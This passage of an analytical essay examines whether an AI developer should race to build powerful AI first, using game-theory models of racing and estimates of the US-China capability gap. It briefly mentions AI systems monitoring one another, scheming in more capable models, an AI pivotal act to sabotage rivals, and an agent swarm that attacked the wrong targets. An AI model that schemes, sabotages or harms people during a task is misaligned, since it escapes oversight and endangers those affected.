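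Estimates of the time the research needs are much longer. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities "could greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it well. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies for the AI Futures Project that getting the risk very low would take many years, even allowing for the companies' "nebulous plans" to speed up safety research with AI. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo agrees, saying in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that alignment is probably solvable, but "not in three months".

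Lifland's and Amodei's estimates of the lead needed to make AI safe differ severalfold, but a lead of less than a month is too short by either estimate. Amodei's is at least twelve times as long. A single company's lead could be enough only if AI sped up the research enormously or the problem turned out to be much easier than both expect.

The AI Futures Project proposes Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The research would be similar to that under Plan C. Developers would set AI systems to monitor one another, use them to build honest systems as good as the top human experts, put vast numbers of those to work on alignment, and try to develop systems whose safety people can understand or even prove. But if alignment remained unsolved, the pause could continue indefinitely, whereas under Plan C the developer has to proceed when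 its rival does, whatever its research has found.

### Six months of research with a one-month lead

Suppose a developer's human staff would need six months of research to make its system safe, and the nearest careless rival is one month behind. With no further research, either company's system has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. The full six months would cut the developer's risk to 5%, and for simplicity, each month contributes equally to that reduction.

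If the developer builds after only one month of research, its risk falls only to about 26%. By the formula for the break-even protective effect, being first must then remove 81% of the rival's risk before building does any good, compared with 12% after the full six months. The gap could be larger or smaller, because research doesn't proceed in equal steps. A month might reveal the worst flaws, or it might achieve nothing if progress depends on a discovery in month five.

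AI could speed up the safety research. Greenblatt expects AI to make safety labour about three times as productive on average between the end of the preparation phase and the point where AI multiplies capabilities labour by fifteen. One month would then yield three of the six months of research needed, bringing the developer's risk down to 17.5% and the break-even protective effect to 49%. Finishing all the research in a month would require a sixfold speed-up, and on Greenblatt's assumption an AI that good at safety research would multiply capabilities labour by about twenty. The developer would have to trust a more powerful system to save time. Some of the work may not speed up at all. If two of the six months go on experiments that take a fixed time to run, extra labour cannot finish the research in one month.

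The developer might instead gain more time by cooperating with a rival. Alexander points out that careful companies can pool their leads. If the rival one month behind is also careful and agrees to pause, the deadline depends on the next company behind them. If that company is six months further back, both leaders can finish their safety work. The agreement then does more for safety than the original lead did. A developer that believes no other company is responsible would not make such an agreement, and would lose most of the time available.

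The developer could instead stop at its chosen level, let a rival overtake it, put everything into safety research and give the rival the results. Greenblatt and his co-author call this "self-immolation". They think it quite plausible that people will one day see it as the obviously right choice, but very unlikely that a chief executive would make it. The usual objection is that the rival would ignore the research. That may be true, but they warn that a company has an incentive to believe it. In the example, the rival would also have had a dangerous system for five months before the full results arrived.

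### When the lead runs out

Even if the research succeeds, the careless rival still finishes its own system. The protective effect depends on what the developer does about that.

A safety method that added only a few per cent to the cost of training might solve the problem, because most rivals would probably adopt it. The developer could then protect the world by publishing the method, without releasing its own system. But a company in a hurry would have good commercial reasons to leave out a method that made AI twice as expensive or much less capable. A developer that wants to protect people from other companies' AI should therefore look for methods that are cheap as well as effective, and might prefer a cheap method that removes half the danger to an expensive one that removes nearly all of it.

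If safety stays expensive, the roadmap requires the developer's AI to outgrow its competitors, help governments regulate them, or sabotage them. Outgrowing or sabotaging them has the same requirements as a decisive strategic advantage or a pivotal act, including an AI far more powerful than a good researcher, which is why CA23's description of Anthropic's strategy ends with one. A developer that says it only wants time for research still has to explain which of these outcomes it expects.

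The AI could also use part of the pause to try to extend it. It might design better ways of checking that nobody is secretly training a dangerous model, or produce demonstrations that persuade governments to act. Greenblatt and his co-author treat this work as a high priority in every phase, since success could move the world from Plan C towards Plan A or B. Inspection methods are also easier to test than a theory of alignment, because one team can try to cheat them while another tries to catch the cheating. A developer with a one-month lead might do more good by helping to extend it to a year than by rushing through a month of alignment research.

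### Whether safety research needs frontier models

Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier depends heavily on the premise that useful safety research requires the most capable models. Amodei applies the same premise to slowing down. He thinks a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when developers don't.

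Amodei has a point about some research. Nobody could have investigated why a swarm of agents attacked the wrong targets before such swarms existed, and researchers learn more in a year from a model that shows a problem than from guessing about it. But time was useful for more than alignment experiments. His essay adds that society needs time to deliberate about how to use AI, and legislators could have started on that with the models of 2023. Companies could also have used the time to secure their computers against theft.

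His argument also supports stopping sooner than he proposes. If today's models are an almost endless gold mine for research, researchers can learn plenty from them before anyone builds a stronger one. A developer that wants to build the next model for safety ought to name a question that researchers can't answer by studying present models. Such questions may well exist, since scheming might appear only in more capable systems, and results from deliberately misaligned stand-ins might not carry over to them. But the same will be true of the next model and the one after it. Unless the developer says in advance which level of capability is enough, the need for better research subjects will justify building indefinitely.

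The premise also doesn't show that a developer must be first. Around the time Anthropic began offering Claude to customers, a commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* said an Anthropic employee had told them the company wanted to stay close to the leading developers, so that its research would be relevant, but not to lead, so as not to accelerate the race. This report is second-hand and old, but the reasoning is still good, because a model a few months behind the best has most of the same faults and is nearly as useful to study.

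Using AI to do safety research gives a stronger reason to be near the front than studying it does, since a better model does more and better work. Even then, a company in second place gets a similar research workforce a few months later, though it can't choose when the most advanced system stops improving. That matters a great deal if the leader is careless. If the leader is careful and gives outside researchers access to its models, they can contribute without building a rival system, and the premise becomes an argument for access.

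### Whether a developer would stop

A company that has spent years and a great deal of money gaining a lead must be willing to use it up at the right moment. Greenblatt and his co-author expect companies to miss that moment by increasing capabilities too fast. They also expect companies to put off a deliberate handoff to AI because they want to stay involved, until AI is doing so much so quickly that people have lost track of it anyway.

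Pausing is harder when a company is unsure how large its lead is. If it thinks it has three months but might have only one, it can safely pause for only one. A longer pause risks letting a competitor overtake it, but resuming after a month may waste two months it could have used. The lead it can safely use is therefore the shortest plausible one, and companies make that shorter by hiding their progress from one another.

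Anthropic has begun to slow itself down a little. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety research, so the rule is a small-scale trial of using a lead for safety. Lifland's group estimates that the rule, if Anthropic kept it throughout the acceleration, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Anthropic also delayed a large training run by six weeks. In the group's forecasting model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continued, though Lifland thinks this slightly understates the effect.

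The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, which is within the two to nine months of Plan C. But the time would be split up, and most of it would pass before the model for which the research matters most exists.

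Amodei presents the 14 days as a first step and wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier company. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Since the rule would bind competitors too, Anthropic could accept this delay without losing any of its lead.

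## Whether racing makes everyone less safe

Premise 5 of the build-first argument is that our trying to be first does not add more danger than it removes. Supporters of racing often skip this premise because they picture the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this formally for two competing economies. In the model, each economy's security depends on how capable its AI is compared with its opponent's, and domination is an immediate danger while misalignment is a future one. An economy that pauses alone to work on safety falls behind, so both cut safety to the minimum. This explains why states might race, but it doesn't show that racing serves them well, because the model assumes that they value relative capability above safety.

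### Changing the payoffs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the same dilemma and revise it in three steps. The table gives one country's payoffs, and only their order within each row matters.

| Version of the game | Both hold back | We race alone | Both race | We hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing carries serious risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
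| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings its own benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the shared risk of a race does not by itself change the best choice. In the second row, racing gives a country a better result whatever its rival does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0). In the third row, racing is at least as good as holding back. A country does better by holding back only in the last row, and only if its rival holds back too (5 against 3). Game theorists call the situation in the last row a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together but either can leave to catch a hare alone. In that game, the best choice depends on what each country expects the other to do. If we took the numbers literally, holding back would be the better choice when the chance that the rival also held back was above one in three.

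The argument therefore relies heavily on the final step, in which cooperation reduces the risk of catastrophe and possibly of war. A sceptic who doubts that China and the United States can cooperate could accept the first two revisions and still support racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would have a stronger case if they also considered that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If it is, the payoff when both race could fall below 0, and a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced, as long as holding back made extinction less likely.

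Katja Grace, who has surveyed hundreds of AI researchers about the risks, rejected the comparison with an arms race in a 2023 essay for Time. One side can get ahead and win a classic arms race, she argued, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, so a side that rushes can lose by doing so. Grace compares the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint, reasoning that someone else might sprint anyway and be less careful.

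Grace argues that whether going slowly is best depends on how much safety a slower pace buys, how far one party's precautions protect the others, how bad it is to come second, how much danger another party adds by speeding up, and how the others respond. A single payoff table doesn't show these factors. Grace adds that people caught in a bad game can often leave it by talking, making commitments that others can check, or asking governments for rules.

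### How much added risk cancels the gain

Premise 5 leaves little room for error. Suppose the first system determines the outcome, so the second adds no danger (*k* = 1). Suppose also that our system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's has a 20% chance, and that racing raises our chance of being first from 30% to 50%.

Without racing, the total risk is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%. With racing, it is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%. Racing therefore lowers the total risk by 2 percentage points, but it does net harm if it adds more than 2 points of risk in other ways.

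Racing could bring the total risk back to 17% in any of several ways. We might cut corners in our hurry, raising our own risk from 10% to 14%. The rival might hurry in response, raising its risk from 20% to 24%. Or both risks might rise by 2 points. Our system could still be safer than the rival's, and we might still win, but racing would not have reduced the total risk.

In general, the gain equals the increase in our chance of being first, multiplied by the difference between the two risks and by *k*. In the example this is 20% × 10% × 1, or 2 points. If being first removed only half of the risk from whichever system came second, the gain would be 1 point. Even a developer that went from no chance of winning to certain victory would gain only 10 points. Racing helps much more if the rival is reckless. If the rival's risk were 60%, the same increase in our chance of winning as in the example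 would produce a gain of 10 points.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give good reasons to expect racing to add risk. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before a more dangerous one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests that warn developers when a system is unsafe, and a warning is of little use to a developer that can't stop without falling too far behind. Legislation and treaties take time too, and faster AI progress doesn't speed them up much. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and that it encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

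None of this gives a figure we could compare with the 2 points. To estimate one, researchers have turned to formal models, which at least show what the figure depends on.

### Trading safety for speed

Much of the later work builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

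In the model, every team has the same enmity, *e*, which measures how much it minds losing to another team. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, it doesn't care which team succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. But the team also runs the extra risk when it would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n* with *n* teams. The two effects balance when *s* = μ/(*e* × *n*), so safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.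 If μ/(*e* × *n*) exceeds 1, the equilibrium is complete safety.

The next table applies their formulas to a race in which μ is 1.5, so that skill can matter somewhat more than cutting corners.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
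| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk. With full enmity and no information, a third team raises it from 25% to 50%. The one exception is when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams then take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

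Lower enmity between competitors always improves safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* supports this with a model of international competition. In the model, if the competitors are only moderately adversarial, the one that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

This is awkward for the build-first argument, whose supporters say it matters a great deal who wins. The worse a developer thinks a rival's victory would be, the higher its *e*, and the more safety it will give up to prevent that victory. Even if the belief is correct, teams that all hold it about one another produce a more dangerous race than teams that don't much mind losing.

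The model is also unfair to the argument in one respect, because it rules out premise 3, that one developer is more careful than the others. All of its teams have the same enmity and attitude to risk, and they differ only in skill. A careful team might enter the race, refuse to lower its safety and sometimes win. The model also leaves out any danger from the losers' systems. Each team chooses its safety only once, so nobody can slow down after seeing a rival do so.

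### What rivals know about one another

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, risk is lowest when no team knows how capable any team, itself included, is. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, because it is unlikely to win otherwise. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for this, though its main findings came from exploratory analysis, and unsafe choices put only the player who made them at risk.

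When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. The leader has to be just unsafe enough that the second team doesn't think overtaking is worth the risk. That safety level equals the gap between the two teams divided by their enmity, *e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which gives a 70% chance of disaster. If the gap is 0.9, the chance is only 10%. A team that knew nothing about its position would have no such reason to match a particular rival.

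Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that information can also reduce the danger. States compete harder when they discover they are close, but they compete less when they discover they are far apart, because the one behind sees little point in cutting corners on safety. In an earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), they traced the result of Armstrong and colleagues to the assumption that the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small its advantage. Real research involves more luck, and when luck plays a large enough part, making capabilities public is often safer than leaving each side to guess about the other.

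The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner's system is dangerous. The more the loser's precautions affect the overall risk, the more dangerous the race becomes, because losers usually take the fewest precautions and each side is tempted to rely on the other's. A developer that hopes to make the world safe by winning may therefore face rivals that take their greatest risks while they are losing.

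A developer can reveal its progress without meaning to. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn people. A warning lets them repair vulnerable software, but it also suggests to competitors that the laboratory is ahead. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased Mythos model had found serious flaws in widely used software, and soon afterwards OpenAI expanded its programme giving trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools. As Ding points out, public records don't show whether the announcement affected OpenAI's plans.

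In Ding's model, a laboratory's warning sometimes leads a rival to speed up. Warnings still make accidents less likely overall if the laboratory's only reward for giving them is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, since it then stays quiet unless a warning would lower that risk. A subsidy for warnings can remove this guarantee, because the laboratory may then speak even when the rival's reaction does more harm than the repairs do good. Laboratories with the most valuable leads also stay silent more often, so the most important warnings may be the hardest to get.

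Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms whose internal models stay hidden for a while before release. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival finds out, which makes restraint harder to sustain. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' result because their teams are already racing and learn only where they stand, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can change their speed when they see what the other is doing. Sharing information is therefore much more likely to help developers who have an agreement to check than developers who learn only who is ahead.

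Even a good agreement could become fragile when one side is close to AGI. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) expects reliable monitoring to calm a race as long as it shows that the rival is years away from AGI. Once monitoring shows that the rival is close, the side that is behind may deploy an unsafe system rather than accept defeat.

### Racing at an expected loss

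Two recent models suggest that companies might not slow down even when AI becomes dangerous enough to threaten their own survival. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI until the market reaches a critical size, but beyond that size they still race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

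Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school that employs Dziuda. If another firm causes a catastrophe, everyone suffers whether or not they took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". A firm trapped in such a race would gain from a rule that slowed everybody, including itself, which offers a less cynical explanation of why AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on AI.

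The same policy can have opposite effects above and below the critical size. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms it can also make AGI safer, because each firm can invest more in both speed and safety. A firm that credibly commits to moving more slowly can also lead its competitors to slow down. This supports a version of Anthropic's race to the top in which the leader has to give up speed. The model doesn't establish the critical size for the real industry. Its firms also make their decisions only once, as Fudenberg and Koh note, so it can't show how restraint might build up or collapse over time.

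Tan's model reaches a bleaker conclusion. Two players decide whether to deploy AGI first. With probability π the system is aligned and the leader wins a prize, *V*. Otherwise both players suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. Deployment costs the leader *I*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

leader = π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower = −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. A player prefers to lead whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, however large *D* is. But leading has a positive expected value only when *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. When *V* is between these two values, players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

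Suppose π is 80%, the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10 and a catastrophe costs 1,000. The leader expects to lose 130 and the follower expects to lose 200, so each player would rather lead. Each prefers to lead whenever the prize exceeds 12.5, although deployment is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 262.5. If the cost of a catastrophe doubles, the second threshold rises to 512.5 but the first stays at 12.5, so the suicide region widens and neither player is deterred.

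Tan then adds the build-first argument to the model by letting a player believe that it is safer than its rival. This belief adds a "saviour premium" to the value of leading, equal to *D* multiplied by the difference between the two players' chances of success. If we think our chance is 90% and the rival's is 80%, the premium in the example is 100. That is ten times the cost of deployment, so we would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. The premium grows with *D*, so the people most afraid of a catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry. Hurrying reduces the risk if they are right about their rival, but both players will hurry if each believes it is the safer one.

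The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other immediately deploys a system that is no safer, so both choices carry the same chance of catastrophe. Tan compares leading only with following, and leaves out the possibility that neither side deploys for another year while both improve their safety. Tan says this describes a race already under way, and contrasts it with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who consider players before a race begins and find that cooperation can be stable if misalignment would do enough harm.

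Prize-sharing would remove the suicide region, since a player guaranteed half the prize has no reason to rush. Tan also proposes requiring developers to set aside money before deployment, which they would lose if they deployed without independent safety certification. This restores some deterrence because only the leader pays. The ideal sum is twice the cost of the catastrophe. Nobody could pay that if the catastrophe were human extinction, but Tan argues that a smaller sum would still help.

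### When danger slows a race

Fudenberg and Koh get nearly the opposite result because the firms in their model can stay safe for longer by waiting. AI is safe below a capability threshold, which rises at a steady rate as research and institutions improve. Once the most capable system passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster, which can grow the further the system goes past it. Each firm cares only about its own profits and can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment.

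When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they mainly study. When the risk is moderate, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects the other to do. When the risk is high, keeping pace is still stable, but constant racing is not. A leader then gains by slowing down, even if its rival never does, because only the most capable system poses a danger. While the leader waits at the safety threshold, the follower is still catching up to a level that is already safe.

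In the middle range, a developer that slows down unilaterally does worse than if it raced, but in one example the loss is small. A leader that waits while its rival races gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once, a difference of about 1.5%. A modest penalty for racing, or a little concern for the rest of humanity, could outweigh that difference.

So a large shared danger deters a developer from racing only if holding back would delay the catastrophe, rather than leave a rival to cause it just as soon. Holding back is more likely to delay it when the leader is far ahead than when a rival is a few weeks behind. Fudenberg and Koh's model makes the choice look easier than it is, because the firms in it know where the safety threshold is. Safety in the model also improves at the same rate whatever the firms do, so a firm can't make AI safer by working harder on alignment.

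Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much competition increases the risk of catastrophe. In the model, three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that served their joint interests would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the chance of a catastrophe on the way from 75% to about 4%.

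These figures illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that racing laboratories spent half their computing power on research. The model leaves out customers' losses from slower progress, and counts only danger that arises before the 18 or 69 months are over. But its explanation of the gap is useful. A laboratory that speeds up gets all the benefit of a better chance at the prize, while its competitors bear most of the added danger.

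Most of the 71-point difference is beyond the control of any one laboratory. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring. A developer can therefore say correctly that stopping on its own would achieve much less than a rule for everyone. But to defend premise 5, it must show that its own racing adds less risk than it removes. In the earlier example, that meant adding less than 2 points, which even a small part of Gan's gap would exceed.

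### When a rival will race whatever we do

The case for racing is strongest when the rival's decision is fixed. Most of the danger of a race then exists already, and joining adds only a little more while greatly reducing the chance that the rival wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this objection but do not say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. In their final table, racing would be the better choice in that case, with a value of 1 against 0 for not racing.

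They reply that such certainty is unrealistic, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too, because it gives the rival a reason to fear domination and evidence that mutual restraint won't work. A country can also try to change its rival's mind through agreements with inspections and penalties or, more dangerously, by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. These are good reasons to doubt that any rival's decision is fixed, but they don't help a country whose offers have failed and whose rival is plainly going ahead.

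For such a country, the earlier calculation becomes more favourable to racing. If the rival is already going as fast as it can, its risk stays at 20% when we join the race, and we need to worry only about our own. Racing still reduces the total risk as long as our system's risk stays below 14%.

In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls competition with China a "suicide race" in which both sides lose if either finishes, because people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. If he is right, our system is about as dangerous as the rival's, and we would gain almost nothing by winning. The case for racing is much stronger if a rival's victory would be terrible even when its AI works as intended. A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* replied that the crux is whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who fears authoritarian rule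 more could accept a considerable risk of losing control to avoid it.

Suppose we think living under a rival's AI would be half as bad as a catastrophe. The expected harm is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 of a catastrophe if the rival wins, and 0.1 if we win. Raising our chance of being first from 30% to 50% now reduces the expected harm by 10 points instead of 2, and we would break even if our own system had a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe.

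This is probably the best argument for racing, but it also shows how a race becomes so dangerous. The 10 points depend on our judgement of life under the rival, which the rival and much of the world may not share. If both sides reason this way and let their risk rise to 30%, the world faces a 30% chance of catastrophe whoever wins, up from 17% before we joined the race.

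## How close rivals are and whether they are racing

A developer that races because a rival is close behind and won't stop ought to have checked both claims, but "competitive pressure" is too vague to check as it stands. It combines five questions:

1. Who could reach the required capability?
2. How far behind the leader are they?
3. How much of their speed comes from copying the leader?
4. Are they trying to get there first?
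5. What would they do if the leader slowed down?

A rival may be close without trying to win, or may be trying hard with too few chips to succeed. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, tells developers not to "race your own shadow", by which he means racing because a rival seems close without checking whether it is. He thinks anyone who wants to race China should rely on people who track the construction of Chinese data centres, rather than on rough estimates of what China could build.

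### Who could reach the capability

Far more organisations want to build AGI than could build it soon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. But according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes three leading American companies competing with a changing group of dozens of Chinese companies.

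Several Chinese companies now compete for the domestic lead, which is fairly new. In November 2025 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models about as capable as China's best. In the spring and summer of 2026 the best Chinese model came first from DeepSeek, then from Z.ai and then from Moonshot. A plan to persuade, buy or sabotage one Chinese rival would therefore leave several others.

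"Dozens" is probably too many if the required capability takes much more computing power than today's models. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and the four biggest American technology companies planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026. On average, each of those four planned to spend about nine times as much that year as Alibaba plans to invest annually.

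China also has trouble making chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022. Chinese companies supplied 41% of their home market for AI chips in 2025, and Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026. But Chinese factories cannot buy the machines that print the finest circuits, so they use older machines, which produce more defective chips and make each usable chip more expensive. Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution think tank in Washington, expects the controls to slow China in the near term but not stop it in the long run.

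Chinese developers have partly avoided the controls by renting computing power abroad, but the US government restricted that too in November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually has six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Moonshot has reasons to exaggerate the harm or play it down. Still, chips and money are the best available evidence of who could reach a capability, because they are much harder to hide than research.

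### How far behind they are

Most estimates of the gap between Chinese and American AI match each Chinese model with an American model that had similar scores and count the months between their releases. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In hacking it was closer to the frontier, matching an Anthropic model from February 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports a similar estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025.

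In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated the gap for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which followed in July. He used two popular indexes that each combine many tests into one score.

| Estimate by | Models compared with the American frontier | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | All leading Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, nine tests in five fields | About 8 |
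| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The last two rows describe the same model. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, at which Kimi K3 is very good. Epoch AI's index covers more kinds of test and gives harder ones appropriate weight. scaling01 projected the trends forward and found that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch AI's. He prefers Epoch AI's index for measuring general ability, and it is also the better choice for assessing a capability as broad as AGI. A developer worried about a particular ability needs a test of that ability.

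Developers can also train for well-known tests, which makes private ones more informative. On a public test of fixing bugs in real software, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 81%. On CAISI's own private test, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, they scored 42% and 78%. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests. Open models, which anyone can download and now come mostly from China, were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

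A rival that looks five months behind overall may be much further behind in the ability that would make it dangerous. The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5.

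Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, which is less useful. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. These claims need not conflict, because a few percentage points on a test can represent either a week's progress or a year's. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 98% on one set of school mathematics problems and Anthropic's far stronger Mythos Preview scored 95%, because the problems were too easy to separate them.

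*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that leads in AI do not last, citing Stanford University's AI Index, in which the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Abiri concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety rules permanently for an advantage that disappears in months. This is reasonable for any one capability, since rivals do match each new model within months. But the American lead has lasted for more than three years on Epoch AI's measure, because the leaders kept improving their models. Whether such a lead is useful depends on what its holder can do in about seven months.

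The gaps between American companies are smaller still. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, thirty days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and the two ranked first and second on the Artificial Analysis index, with Kimi K3 third. OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores on that index have followed almost the same path, while Google had fallen behind the Chinese leaders by July. Epoch AI's index shows Anthropic improving faster than OpenAI, but part of the difference comes from an estimated score for a model Anthropic did not release publicly. A company that says it must beat its American rivals is therefore concerned with a lead of weeks, compared with months for a government worried about China.

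### Models that outsiders cannot test

A lead is the time a rival still needs to reach the leader's present capability. Nearly all the estimates above instead measure how long ago the leader was at the rival's present level, which scaling01 calls the backward-looking gap. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. If the leader is 10 points ahead and gains 2 points a month while the rival gains 1, the leader was at the rival's present level five months ago, but the rival will need ten months to reach the leader's present level.

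scaling01 estimated a backward-looking gap of about five months for Kimi K3. His central estimates of when Chinese companies would match Mythos Preview ranged from 8.6 to 11 months after Anthropic announced it. These forecasts are much less certain because they assume recent trends will continue and use an estimated score for Mythos Preview.

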